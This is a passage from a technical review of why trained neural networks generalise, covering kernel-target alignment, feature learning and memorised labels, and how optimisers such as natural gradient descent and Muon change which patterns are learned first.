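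They also prove that an ordinary ridge is the best quadratic penalty only if the weights are unrelated to the variances. The best one penalises each direction in inverse proportion to the expected squared weight there. Setting that penalty requires knowledge of the signal that is rarely available, whereas choosing the size of an ordinary ridge requires only held-out data. *A Ridge Too Far* (2025) cites work on cross-validation over ranges of ridge sizes that include negative values.

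### When a ridge or early stopping helps

A positive ridge is most useful when the tail has too few weak features to absorb the noise without much effect on predictions. With 100 weak features instead of 100,000, the example has 110 features for 100 training examples, and noise adds 10.1s² to the error. A ridge of 10 reduces this to 0.25s² but raises the error on a noiseless strong target from 0.13% to 2.9%. The ridge therefore lowers the total error unless the noise variance is below about 0.3% of the signal's.

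In *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021) trace this sensitivity to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix. Their bound on the error of gradient descent contains a noise term proportional to s²/n divided by the square of that eigenvalue. For features of equal variance, the eigenvalue behaves like (√(d/n) − 1)², so it goes to zero as the number of features approaches the number of examples. A ridge penalty keeps it away from zero. Kuzborskij and colleagues expect early stopping to have the same effect, but their bound does not show this because its noise terms do not depend on the number of steps.

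For large training sets, a ridge also removes the dependence on the spectrum. Mallinar and colleagues find that any fixed positive ridge makes kernel regression benign as n grows, if the kernel can represent the target. In their simulations, the error of a Gaussian kernel shrank towards zero with a ridge of 0.1 but diverged without one.

Early stopping worked similarly for their neural networks. They trained Wide ResNets to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in SVHN, with some training labels flipped. When they stopped training at the best moment, the test error approached zero as the training set grew, even with many wrong labels. When they trained to interpolation, the error levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the share of wrong labels. A smaller network trained on a constant target with noisy labels came close to the lowest possible test error early on. Its test error began to rise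 once its training error fell below the noise variance.

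## How training changes the directions

The derivations and bounds so far require a feature matrix that stays the same, or nearly so, throughout training. In practical networks this matrix changes, so a direction that is large at the end of training may have been small at the start. If the labels lie along the large directions after training, the features may have suited the task from the beginning, as premise 2 assumes, or gradient descent may have reshaped them to fit the training labels.

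Premise 1 still holds in a local form. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) note in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* that, at any moment, a small gradient step changes the outputs along each eigenvector of the current tangent kernel in proportion to the eigenvalue times the remaining error along that eigenvector. The fixed-feature theory does not account for how the eigenvectors and eigenvalues change during training.

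### What one gradient step adds

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed the first gradient step in a network with one hidden layer of N units,

f(x) = (1/√N) · Σ a_j g(w_j · x),

where g is a smooth activation function. The output weights a_j keep their small random starting values, and the step changes only the w_j.

At the start the outputs are close to zero, so the error on each example is close to its label y_i. The gradient for w_j is a sum over examples, in which y_i, a_j and the slope of g at w_j · x_i multiply the input x_i. The slopes differ between examples, but for the random inputs in this analysis the differences largely cancel, so we can replace each slope by its average μ. The step then adds to w_j approximately

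(ημ/n) · a_j · Σ y_i x_i.

The vector Σ y_i x_i is the same for every unit, and only the multiplier a_j differs, so the change in the weight matrix is approximately rank one. Ba and colleagues prove that the relative error of this approximation is at most of order log²n/√n.

For a new input x, the gradient step changes the weighted input to unit j by a multiple of Σ y_i (x_i · x). With two classes, this sum is the total similarity of x to the positive examples minus its total similarity to the negative ones. Each unit responded only to its own random direction before the step, but afterwards all units also respond to this sum. A pattern that many features share has a large singular value, so the step creates or enlarges a singular direction built from the labels.

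As a simplified picture, suppose the first step adds one column, equal to half of Ky, to the toy table of canary, salmon, oak and rose. If animals are labelled +1 and plants −1, then Ky = 3y, and the squared singular value along y rises from 3 to 12, passing the 7 of the pattern all four items share. If canary and oak are labelled +1 and salmon and rose −1, then Ky = y, and the value rises only from 1 to 2. A first step of the same size therefore raises the value much more when the labels are already well aligned.

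The new component also has to stand out from the random starting weights. For a noiseless linear target of variance 1, with d input dimensions, write θ² = (ημ)²(1 + d/n). In the limit where n, d and N grow in proportion, the top singular vector of the new weight matrix is uncorrelated with the target's direction if θ⁴ is below N/d. Above that threshold, the squared cosine of the angle between them is

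[1/(1 + d/n)] · [1 − (N/d + θ²)/(θ²(θ² + 1))].

With four examples per input dimension and as many units as input dimensions, the threshold is ημ ≈ 0.89. For these sizes, the squared cosine is 0.64 at ημ = 2.

This theorem is about the weights. In simulations, Ba and colleagues found that the top singular direction of the hidden layer's feature matrix on a fresh sample correlates with that sample's labels. They conjectured a formula for the correlation by replacing the features with Gaussian ones, but did not prove it.

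The features after one gradient step can provably predict better than the starting features. The proof considers ridge regression on the hidden layer, fitted with a separate training sample, when the inputs are Gaussian and the target depends on only one direction of the input. When the sample size n, the input dimension d and the network width N grow in proportion, ridge regression with the starting features, the starting tangent kernel or any standard kernel based on distances or dot products can learn only the linear part of such a target. One step with a learning rate that stays constant as the network grows gives a lower error than the starting features, but still leaves the nonlinear part unlearned. With a learning rate proportional to √N, the new features can also capture nonlinear parts of the target. If the activation and the target are both the error function (a smooth S-shaped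 curve), the prediction error is at most of order d/n, so it approaches zero as n grows relative to d.

### Alignment before the loss falls

The first step already shows that the features can turn towards the labels while the outputs are still almost zero. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment and work out when it happens. Their simplest case is the two-layer linear network f(x) = aᵀWx, trained on a linear target β · x with ‖β‖ = 1. The inputs are whitened, as in the two-layer analysis by Saxe and colleagues. The tangent kernel of this network is

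K(x, x′) = xᵀWᵀWx′ + ‖a‖² x · x′.

The second term treats all input directions alike, but the first can favour some of them.

Let α be the scale of the starting weights. While the weights are small, W grows at a rate proportional to aβᵀ and a grows at a rate proportional to Wβ, so both grow exponentially. After a time of order 1 (with a learning rate of 1), the growing part dominates, W is close to a multiple of aβᵀ, and the kernel is close to a multiple of xᵀ(ββᵀ + I)x′. The loss has barely changed by then, because the output is a product of two layers that are both still small. The loss starts to fall only after a time of about ln(1/α²), which is about 9 for α = 0.01. From then on the kernel grows in scale but hardly changes shape.

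If the kernel changes only in scale, the network's predictions follow the same path during training, only at a different speed. The trained network therefore computes nearly the same function as kernel regression with its final kernel, and the difference shrinks as α does. The fixed-kernel algebra can then be used again, but with a kernel that depends on the training labels.

The change of shape is modest in this example. The eigenvalue for the target's direction ends up twice as large as the others, or L times as large in a linear network with L layers. With 100 input dimensions, kernel-target alignment rises from 0.10 to 0.20 for two layers and to 0.29 for three. In networks with three or more layers, the alignment time and the fitting time grow at the same rate as α shrinks, so small initial weights no longer guarantee a gap between them, though alignment still came first in the simulations.

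Atanasov and colleagues found the same order of events in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of 0s and 1s. The kernel's alignment with the labels levelled off at about time 50, before the loss and the kernel's scale began to change at about time 300. Regression with the final kernel reproduced the network's predictions on test images well, but regression with the initial kernel did not. A Wide ResNet trained on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images behaved similarly.

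If the inputs are not whitened and have covariance Σ, the first layer initially turns towards Σβ instead of β. If β has equal components along two input directions with variances 10 and 1, 99% of the squared length of Σβ lies along the first. The preference for high-variance directions therefore affects which features the network builds, as well as which it fits first. The kernel then turns back towards β while the loss is falling, so the alignment is no longer silent. When Atanasov and colleagues trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 images with different degrees of whitening, the final kernel described the network less well as the data became less white, though still much better than the starting kernel did.

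### Tangent features in standard networks

Baratin and colleagues tracked the tangent kernel while training ordinary image classifiers, without whitening. They computed it on batches of 100 images with ten outputs each, which gives 1,000 eigenvalues. To summarise these, they rescaled them to sum to 1 and took the exponential of their entropy, which is another kind of effective rank.

When VGG19, a convolutional network, was trained on CIFAR-10, the average eigenvalue grew more than a hundredfold by the time the network fitted the training set, and the larger eigenvalues grew fastest. The effective rank fell early in training to less than 10% of its starting value, and the largest 40 eigenvalues grew to more than 70% of the total. Centred kernel-target alignment rose over the same period. Fully connected networks on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 showed the same trend, and greater depth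 and larger learning rates strengthened it.

They interpret this as implicit regularisation: a large network compresses itself onto a few directions that matter for the task. To turn the idea into a number, they start from a linear model whose features may change between steps. If step t moves the weights by at most m_t while the feature matrix is Φ_t, the Rademacher complexity is at most

(1/n) · Σ_t m_t ‖Φ_t‖,

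where ‖Φ_t‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Features that stretch along the label direction and shrink elsewhere keep this sum low, because short steps are then enough to fit the labels. For a neural network they take the sum of ‖Δw_t‖ · ‖Φ_t‖ over training, where Δw_t is the actual step and Φ_t the current Jacobian.

One demonstration is an algorithm for linear models that rescales each singular direction after every training step, in proportion to the remaining error along it. On a regression problem with one useful feature, ten noise features and 50 examples, it reached a lower test error than gradient descent.

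Baratin and colleagues' complexity measure rose and fell with the gap between training and test error when they widened a hidden layer of a network trained on MNIST, corrupted more of the MNIST labels, or added channels to VGG19. Only one of the other measures they compared did so in all three cases. They call their measure heuristic because a network's feature matrices depend on its training labels. The same dependence prevented the earlier bounds from using the final kernel.

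### Hidden layers and transfer

Imani and colleagues measured the activations of hidden layers instead of the Jacobian. They trained fully connected networks on the CT scan data and on the first two classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying depth, width, activation function, optimiser and batch size. In every setting, training raised the alignment of the last hidden layer above that of both the raw inputs and the untrained layer, on test data as well as training data.

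Training also increased alignment in networks with linear activations, whose layers cannot make two classes any more separable than they were in the inputs. The gain comes only from stretching some directions relative to others. After training, layers closer to the output were better aligned than earlier ones, the reverse of the order before training. Adding layers did not consistently raise the final alignment.

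Features that align with one task may also suit related tasks. Imani and colleagues tested this using functions with a known relation, such as "if A exceeds 0.5 then B, else C", each depending on three of six random variables. They trained a network on one function and then measured how well its hidden layer aligned with other functions. Alignment increased for a function of the same three variables in a different order and decreased for a function of the other three. They then fitted linear models to 100 examples of each target function. The trained layer gave the lowest test error on the related function, but did worse than both the raw inputs and the untrained layer on the unrelated one.

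The pattern held for image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Training greatly increased the alignment between the last hidden layer's features and the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tasks, on which the networks had not been trained. The networks' features were also better aligned than two kinds of hand-designed image features, and linear models trained on the networks' features learned faster and had lower test error.

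In another experiment, they divided the ImageNet classes into 449 natural and 551 artificial ones, pretrained a network on each group, and fine-tuned it on the natural or artificial classes of CIFAR-10. They used a ResNet18 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Target classes | Pretrained on the similar group | Pretrained on the other group |
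|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | natural | 94.55 | 90.49 |
| ResNet18 | artificial | 97.14 | 95.70 |
| Vision transformer | natural | 84.33 | 83.10 |
| Vision transformer | artificial | 92.80 | 91.00 |

Pretraining on the similar group also gave higher alignment, averaged over pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Each group did better on its own kind of target, so the result cannot be due to one group being better overall. But the experiment does not isolate alignment as the cause, since pretraining on similar images changes much else about a network.

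### Memorised labels align too

An experiment by Imani and colleagues shows that some of these measurements can prove little. They took 10,000 MNIST images from two digit classes and shuffled the labels to remove any relation to the images. The shuffled label vector was spread roughly evenly over the singular directions of the raw pixels. After they trained a network with three hidden layers on these labels for 1,000 passes through the data, the label vector lay mostly along the top singular directions of the last hidden layer.

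These labels contained nothing to generalise, so a network can have high alignment between its trained features and the training labels when it has only memorised those labels. The trained ResNet20's largest Jacobian directions had likewise absorbed part of the label noise. Someone who measured alignment only after training, and only on the training set, would find premise 2 confirmed even for random labels.

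The one-step calculation shows how this arises. The first step adds the pattern XXᵀy across the training inputs, where X is the matrix of those inputs and y is the vector of labels. Each example's label contributes to its own entry of the pattern, whether or not the label is related to the input. The next table gives the squared cosine between this pattern and y for Gaussian inputs, in the limit of large n and d. The true labels are a noiseless linear function of the input.

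| Examples per input dimension | True labels, training inputs | True labels, new inputs | Random labels, training inputs | Random labels, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| ¼ | 86% | 20% | 80% | 0% |

With few examples per dimension, measurements on the training inputs hardly differ between real and random labels after a single training step. So measuring early in training, before the network has fitted the labels, is not enough.

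Early measurements are more useful when only some labels are wrong. Baratin and colleagues added 1,000 images with random labels to 10,000 ordinary MNIST images and computed alignment separately for the two groups. Alignment rose faster and further for the ordinary images. In a VGG19 trained with heavy label noise, alignment while test accuracy was improving was much higher on test images, which had correct labels, than on the noisy training set. The effective rank of the kernel on training images stayed low during this period and rose again once test accuracy began to fall. While test accuracy was improving, the features were therefore moving towards what could be predicted from the images, despite the noise in the training labels.

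Memorising training labels can raise a network's alignment with those labels, but it does not help the network align with the labels of examples it has not seen. The increase in alignment that Imani and colleagues found on test data is therefore better evidence than the more numerous results on training data. But high held-out alignment is close to a measurement of test performance, because a linear model will predict well if a few large directions of the network's features contain the labels of new examples. Such a result shows where the useful signal is, but does not explain why training put it there.

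Theorems about fixed features also apply when a network learns its features from one dataset and a linear model is then trained on those features using a fresh dataset, because the features don't depend on the new data. Ba and colleagues rely on this when they fit the ridge regression on a separate sample. Feature transfer from ImageNet relies on it too.

Features learned by memorising random labels also transfer poorly. Imani and colleagues used Office-31, a collection of photographs of 31 kinds of object from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital camera. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet18 on images from one source with random labels, then fine-tuned it on correctly labelled images from another. Accuracy on the digital camera images was 88.0% without the random-label stage, 30.7% after random labels on webcam images, and 4.7% after random labels on Amazon images, where chance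 is about 3%. Alignment with the target labels fell in all six pairings of sources, and it fell most where accuracy fell most.

### What the starting kernel can predict

Alignment before training can't reflect memorisation, because the features don't yet depend on the labels. How it relates to the trained network is a separate question, which Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) tested directly in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* They kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced the labels with the signs of eigenfunctions of a network's starting tangent kernel, creating a series of tasks, each less aligned with the kernel than the one before. They trained three networks, from a small fully connected one to a ResNet18, along with the linearised version of each.

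Validation accuracy fell from the leading to the trailing eigenfunctions, both for the networks and for their linearised versions. The ResNet18 also took longer to fit the trailing eigenfunctions and moved its weights further. Alignment at the start of training therefore predicts the order of difficulty of these tasks, even for a network whose kernel changes.

The starting kernel can rank tasks correctly without predicting how well the network does. On the eigenfunction tasks, the linearised models were much more accurate than the networks. In a second series, where each label was the sign of the input's component along one direction, the starting kernel again ranked the tasks correctly, but the networks were much more accurate than the linearised models. With the ten CIFAR-10 classes grouped into two sets of five, some networks beat their linearised versions by a wide margin, mostly when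 the training set was large. With little data, a network can fit the labels without moving its weights far, so the linear approximation stays accurate.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues justify using kernel-target alignment with a lemma that the squared norm needed to represent a target is at least a constant divided by its alignment. This lower bound does not guarantee a small norm for well-aligned targets. The target in the earlier example had an alignment of 0.99 but a squared norm of about 10,000. The lemma alone therefore does not ensure that alignment works as a ranking, but it does here because of how these tasks vary.

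They also trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the 500th eigenfunction. The kernel's alignment with that eigenfunction grew far more than its alignment with any other of the first 1,000. The relative alignments of the others hardly changed, so the kernel mainly stretches along one axis, the target. The gradient also adds a single direction in the one-step analysis.

To find out what this stretching does, they compared two linear models trained to predict the sign of the 400th eigenfunction. The models differed only in the kernel. One used a ResNet18's starting kernel, and the other used the same network's kernel after training on the task. The model with the trained kernel fitted the training labels much faster, but its test accuracy was far lower, about the same as the network's. Kernels taken after only a few passes through the data were already worse than the starting one.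 On the grouped CIFAR-10 classes, by contrast, the change in the kernel greatly improved test accuracy for some networks.

This is strong evidence that the changing kernel can cause both the fast training and the overfitting. The eigenfunction tasks show that feature learning can hurt generalisation, but they favour the starting kernel because it defines them, and natural labels do not come from a network's own random initialisation.

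### Too much feature learning

How far the features move depends on settings that practitioners control. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, vary the strength of feature learning by multiplying a network's output by a constant c and dividing the learning rate by c. With a small c, the weights must change a lot before the outputs match the labels, so the features change a lot too. With a large c, small weight changes are enough, and the network stays close to its linearised version.

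They trained VGG19 and three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for many combinations of c and learning rate, and kept only the settings in which all three repeats reached more than 99% training accuracy. Test accuracy in each network peaked at an intermediate c. For one network on CIFAR-100, the best accuracy was 53.57% at the usual c = 1 and 59.76% at c = 1/16. Tuning the learning rate alone would have missed this gain. On dog pictures made by an image generator, the gain from choosing the best c grew with the number of dimensions along which the pictures varied.

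These results contradict the view that stronger feature learning always generalises better if training lasts long enough. To explain them, Yeom and colleagues study a two-layer ReLU network trained on a logistic loss, in which a smaller scale α of the starting weights gives stronger feature learning. Each input is y · m plus noise of standard deviation s in every dimension, where m is a fixed unit vector. The best possible classifier points along m.

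Early in training, while the loss is still high, the weights of the units that respond to the positive class turn towards the average of the positive training examples, which is the same kind of label-weighted sum as in the one-step analysis. The smaller α is, the longer this phase lasts and the closer the weights get to the direction of that average, with a remaining angle proportional to √α. Yeom and colleagues then argue, partly from an approximation they check numerically, that the direction changes little while the loss falls. "Alignment" here means the angle between the classifier and the training mean, rather than the alignment between labels and singular directions.

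The training mean is itself inaccurate because it contains noise from the finite sample. The paper's main theorem bounds the excess error over the best possible classifier by the sum of two terms. The first, over-alignment, is the error remaining for the best direction in the cone around the training mean that the classifier can occupy. It grows as α shrinks and the cone narrows until it no longer contains m. The second, over-fitting, reflects how much the classifier can vary within the cone, and its bound grows with α. The optimal α balances the two terms.

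The theorem establishes a trade-off within an upper bound, which does not prove that the error itself is lowest at an intermediate α. In the simulations, the two parts of the actual error did trade off. However, the noise in this model is equally strong in every direction, so without prior knowledge of m, no rule that uses only the same examples has a lower error, averaged over possible directions m, than taking the direction of the training mean. If a larger α helps, the gain must come from somewhere else, such as the examples of the other class, which also carry information about m.

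The theorem also assumes that any two training examples have a positive dot product once each is multiplied by its label, which in high dimensions requires weak noise. In the limit where Yeom and colleagues find the trade-off, s² shrinks in proportion to 1/(n ln n). For n = 50, with the constants in their formula set to 1, the training mean is 45° away from m, but a classifier pointing in that direction would misclassify only about two new examples in 10²³. The drop of several percentage points in the image experiments must therefore have causes outside this model.

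One of the theory's predictions did hold in practice. Differentiating the bound gives an optimal c of at most order 1/(n²h), where h is the network's width, so doubling the training set should divide the optimum by about four and doubling the width should halve it. The best values of c closely followed this rule when Yeom and colleagues varied the width and training set size of five-layer convolutional networks.

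## Whether gradient descent is responsible

Premise 1 is that gradient descent fits the large singular directions first and ends at an exact fit with small weights. Both claims could be true without being the reason trained networks predict well. Researchers test whether they are the reason by changing the training procedure while keeping the data and the architecture the same.

### Fitting every direction at one rate

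Gradient descent is slow along small directions because the factor σ_i² multiplies its progress there. A preconditioner is a matrix P that rescales the gradient before each step:

w ← w − ηPΦᵀ(Φw − y).

Second-order optimisers set P to the inverse of the curvature, the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. For a linear model with squared error, the curvature is ΦᵀΦ, which has the eigenvalue σ_i² along v_i. In an overparameterised model some eigenvalues are zero, so P inverts only the others. The equation for each direction becomes

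a_i ← a_i + η(c_i/σ_i − a_i),

and after t steps from zero the output along u_i is [1 − (1 − η)^t] · c_i. The singular value has dropped out. With η = 0.1, the model has fitted 65% of every label component after ten steps, whether the direction is large or small.

The weight along v_i still converges to c_i/σ_i, so training ends at the same minimum-norm solution. In a linear model trained to interpolation, the order in which gradient descent fits the directions therefore does not affect the test error.

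The order of learning matters if training stops early. With preconditioning, the weights at step t equal the minimum-norm solution multiplied by 1 − (1 − η)^t, so stopping early shrinks all predictions equally and filters out no noise. A classifier that predicts the sign of the output gives the same answers from the first step onward.

### A preconditioner that changes the solution

*When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) studies a preconditioner that does change the end point, the inverse Fisher information matrix used in natural gradient descent. For this linear model, the Fisher matrix is the population covariance of the features, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. Training then works like ordinary gradient descent on features rescaled to have equal variance in every direction. Among the exact fits, it selects the one with the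 smallest mean squared output over the population, which is usually not the one with the smallest weights.

The rescaling removes the large directions. In the worked example with ten strong features, 1,000 weak ones and 100 training examples, all 1,010 features end up with the same variance, and the model recovers about 10% of every coefficient. The average-case formula gives these errors:

| | Gradient descent | Natural gradient descent |
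|---|---|---|
| Noiseless target in the strong features | 1.0% | 90% |
| Noiseless target in the weak features | 99% | 90% |
| Error added by label noise of variance s² | 0.20s² | 0.11s² |

Gradient descent and natural gradient descent both fit all 100 labels. Natural gradient descent always has the lower total error for the weak target, but for the strong target it does only if the noise variance is more than about ten times the signal variance.

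Amari and colleagues proved the general version of both results. Natural gradient descent has the smallest error from noise among a broad class of preconditioners. Without noise, whether it or gradient descent has the lower error depends on how the signal is spread across the principal directions. In their model, the expected squared weight along each direction is proportional to λ_i^r, where λ_i is the variance of that direction, so the expected squared label component is proportional to λ_i^(1+r). At r = −1 this component is the same in every direction. At r = 0 the weights are unrelated to the variances, but the labels are already aligned with the high-variance directions, as in Artemiou and Li's model. Gradient descent has the lower error only when r is above a threshold between these two values, so its preference for high-variance directions helps when the labels are aligned with them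 strongly enough and hurts otherwise.

They checked this on small ReLU networks that learned to imitate the outputs of another network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. With more label noise, both gradient descent and natural gradient descent got worse, but gradient descent got worse faster. Natural gradient descent also began to outperform gradient descent when the imitated network lay further from the starting point in directions with small curvature. When they estimated the Fisher matrix from fewer unlabelled images, the results of natural gradient descent moved back towards those of gradient descent, as the linear theory predicts.

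Early stopping complicates the comparison because the error from noise grows throughout training. Gradient descent stopped early can therefore beat natural gradient descent even where it would do worse at convergence. In kernel regression, a preconditioner between the two reaches the best possible error rate in far fewer steps than gradient descent. In one proven case, gradient descent needs on the order of n^(2/3) steps and the preconditioned method on the order of log n. For 10,000 examples, that is roughly 460 steps against 9, ignoring constants. Fitting small directions quickly therefore need not reduce accuracy if training stops in time.

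The theory does not cover Adam and other optimisers whose rescaling changes during training. On ResNet20, the labels were at least as well aligned with the final Jacobian after training with Adam as after training with stochastic gradient descent.

### Muon and orthogonalised updates

Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the order in a different way. The weights of a network layer form a matrix, and so does their gradient. Muon sets all the non-zero singular values of the gradient matrix to about 1, so that every singular direction in the update has about the same strength. Computing the singular value decomposition exactly at each step would be too slow, so Muon approximates the result by applying a polynomial to the matrix five times. Theorists study a simplified version called spectral gradient descent, which uses the exact decomposition and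 does not average over past gradients (momentum).

These are singular directions of a layer's gradient, not of Φ. For a linear model with one output, the gradient is a vector with only one singular value, so orthogonalising it changes only its length. With small steps, such a model still fits the directions of Φ with large singular values first.

The difference appears when the weights are matrices. In a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs, let θ be the strength with which the network reproduces a pattern whose target strength is s. If the layers are balanced, each has weight √θ along the pattern, and the gradient for each layer is √θ(s − θ). Gradient descent therefore learns the strongest patterns first, as Saxe and colleagues derived. Spectral gradient descent replaces the gradient's size along each pattern with 1, so √θ grows at the same constant rate for every pattern until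 θ reaches s. The time to learn a pattern is then proportional to √s, so the weakest patterns are learned first.

The table uses the earlier example of two patterns with strengths 10 and 1, both starting at 0.001.

| Training method | Weak pattern learned when the strong one is half learned |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, one layer | 50% |
| Gradient descent, two layers | 0.25% |
| Spectral gradient descent, two layers, full batch | 100% |
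| Spectral gradient descent, two layers, strong gradient noise | 9% |

The last row comes from *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026). In practice each update uses a small random batch of examples, so the gradient is noisy. Suppose two patterns have gradients of 10 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. Without noise, both would take a step of size 1. With noise, each step is only somewhat more likely to go in the right direction than the wrong one, and the average steps are 0.38 and 0.04. The average steps are again roughly proportional to the gradients, which restores much of the ordering. In deeper linear networks the ordering becomes stronger and approaches that of the two-layer network under gradient descent.

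Jacobs and Burkholz assume that the noise is equally strong in all directions and shrinks with the loss, which is only roughly true of real batch noise. In their tests on trained networks, a vision transformer trained with Muon on ImageNet had a lower effective rank with smaller batches at every learning rate they tried. In one part of its attention layers, the effective rank was about 42% higher at the largest batch size than at the smallest. For a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. These measurements are of the finished weights, so they don't show the order in which the networks learned anything.

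### What Muon learns instead

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, looked for tasks in which the loss of ordering hurts. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the digit. A network could classify the training images by the handwriting or by the pixel, but ordinary test images had only the handwriting.

Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks that could identify a digit from its handwriting or from a pixel assigned to it. Stochastic gradient descent relied on the handwriting alone for much longer than Muon did. When an image of one digit contained the pixel of another, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent mostly followed the handwriting, and the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. Stochastic gradient descent reached the higher peak accuracy on ordinary digits when the pixel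 was faint, but Muon did when it was bright. A preference for the strongest feature helps only if that feature is the right one, which is the same condition that Amari and colleagues found for linear models.

In a second task, a linear network had seven input sources, seven output sources and a shared hidden layer. Each source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 differently, but the underlying mapping was always the same. The network trained on 14 of the 49 possible pairings. With stochastic gradient descent, it also gave correct outputs for the other 35, and its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the size of the underlying task. With spectral gradient descent, it fitted the training pairings just as well but failed on the other 35, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank.

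In the third task, a small transformer predicted the next number in sequences counting around a cycle of eight. The training sequences included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent handled steps of −2 almost as well as steps of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2.

Dragutinović and colleagues found that changing the order of the data did not improve Muon's results, but making the weights learn in a set order did. This is fairly direct evidence that the order of learning matters here. Their experiments with the pixel and the seven sources used small batches, so batch noise does not always restore enough of the ordering. All three tasks are artificial, designed to have a shared structure that a network can miss.

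### Where the weights end up

Training can continue after a network fits the labels exactly, so the end point matters too. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, gradient descent tends towards the direction with the widest margin for a given sum of squared weights. When the weights form a matrix, the square root of this sum is the matrix's Frobenius norm. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis proved in 2025 that exact spectral gradient descent instead widens the margin relative to the spectral norm, which is the matrix's largest singular value.

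*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) showed that the version of Muon used in practice does not keep this preference. Before orthogonalising, Muon divides the gradient by its norm plus a constant of 10⁻⁷, which prevents division by zero. As the loss approaches zero, the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant, so the division multiplies every gradient by roughly the same number. The polynomial Muon uses to orthogonalise is also nearly linear for tiny inputs, and five rounds multiply them by about 485. The update is therefore roughly proportional to the gradient, and Muon converges to the same direction as gradient descent.

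In the smallest example, the Frobenius norm favours weights in the ratio 2 to 1 and the spectral norm favours equal weights. With the constant, Muon moved the weights to a ratio of 2 to 1. Without it, five rounds of the standard polynomial gave a ratio between 5 to 9 and 3 to 4, which neither norm favours. The theorem covers linear classifiers trained on all the examples at once, and the effect needs gradients so small that the model must have fitted nearly every example with a wide margin. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the parts of training in which a large model learns most of what it knows.

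Whether the spectral preference would help or hurt depends on how the noise is arranged. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) studies matrix inputs. Each input is the sum of a class signal and a random "shortcut" matrix unique to that example, which a model can use to memorise a wrong label. The shortcuts either all share one right singular direction or spread over many.

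In a simulation with 100 examples, 45% of the labels flipped and 100,000 dimensions for the shortcuts, gradient descent and spectral gradient descent both fitted every label after one step. With shared directions, spectral gradient descent classified new examples almost perfectly after long training, while gradient descent stayed close to chance. With spread-out shortcuts, gradient descent did much better than spectral gradient descent.

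Orthogonalisation explains the result for spectral gradient descent. Shortcuts that share a direction form a single singular direction in the weights, and in theory that direction and the signal both get a weight of 1. Spread-out shortcuts occupy 100 directions with a weight of 1 each, while the leading term of the theorem gives the signal a weight of about 0.003. The result for gradient descent has the same explanation as benign overfitting. Spread-out shortcuts involve about D² weak features instead of D, where D is the number of shortcut dimensions, so memorising them disturbs new predictions less.

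In both arrangements, one step of spectral gradient descent could fit the corrupted labels and generalise well, but under the conditions of the theorems, further training made the classifier worse. Zero training error is therefore not enough to tell when to stop training.

### What Muon's success implies

Developers have adopted Muon for large models because it trains them faster. Dragutinović and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight language model. If good predictions required strictly sequential learning, large models trained with Muon should predict badly, and they do not. It is therefore hard to defend a strong version of premise 1, in which networks generalise only because they learn the strongest patterns first.

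Weaker versions of the claim still hold. Language models see most of their training text only a few times and do not fit it exactly, so the puzzle of harmless interpolation hardly arises for them. They also train on a great deal of data. In the average-case formula, the threshold κ/n that separates directions worth fitting from the rest falls as the training set grows, so an optimiser that quickly fits weaker patterns does less harm. In the tasks on which Muon failed, training accuracy was perfect and some cases were missing from the training data.

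The comparison also lacks a control because, as Dragutinović and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to train models at that scale with plain stochastic gradient descent without training becoming unstable. They cite a 2026 experiment by Liu, Wang and Zhang in which GPT-2, an older language model, memorised more when trained and fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam or stochastic gradient descent. So Muon may well have a drawback at larger scale that speed comparisons do not measure.

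### The scale of the starting weights

Another way to test gradient descent's role is to keep the optimiser and change only the starting weights. In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) did this with a network with one hidden layer, varying the standard deviation σ of the first layer's random starting weights. With sine as the activation function, the network always fitted the training set perfectly, but as σ increased, its test accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN fell from good to the level of random guessing.

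The kernel matrix explains why. If the first layer stays close to its starting weights, the similarity of two inputs x and x′ is approximately proportional to exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2). For inputs at a distance of 1, this is 0.61 when σ = 1 and about four in a million when σ = 5. At σ = 5 the kernel matrix is therefore almost a multiple of the identity, so all directions are about the same size. As with the earlier diagonal kernel, the model fits any labels but outputs almost 0 for every new input. Gradient descent still behaves exactly as premise 1 describes, but its preference for large directions has almost no effect.

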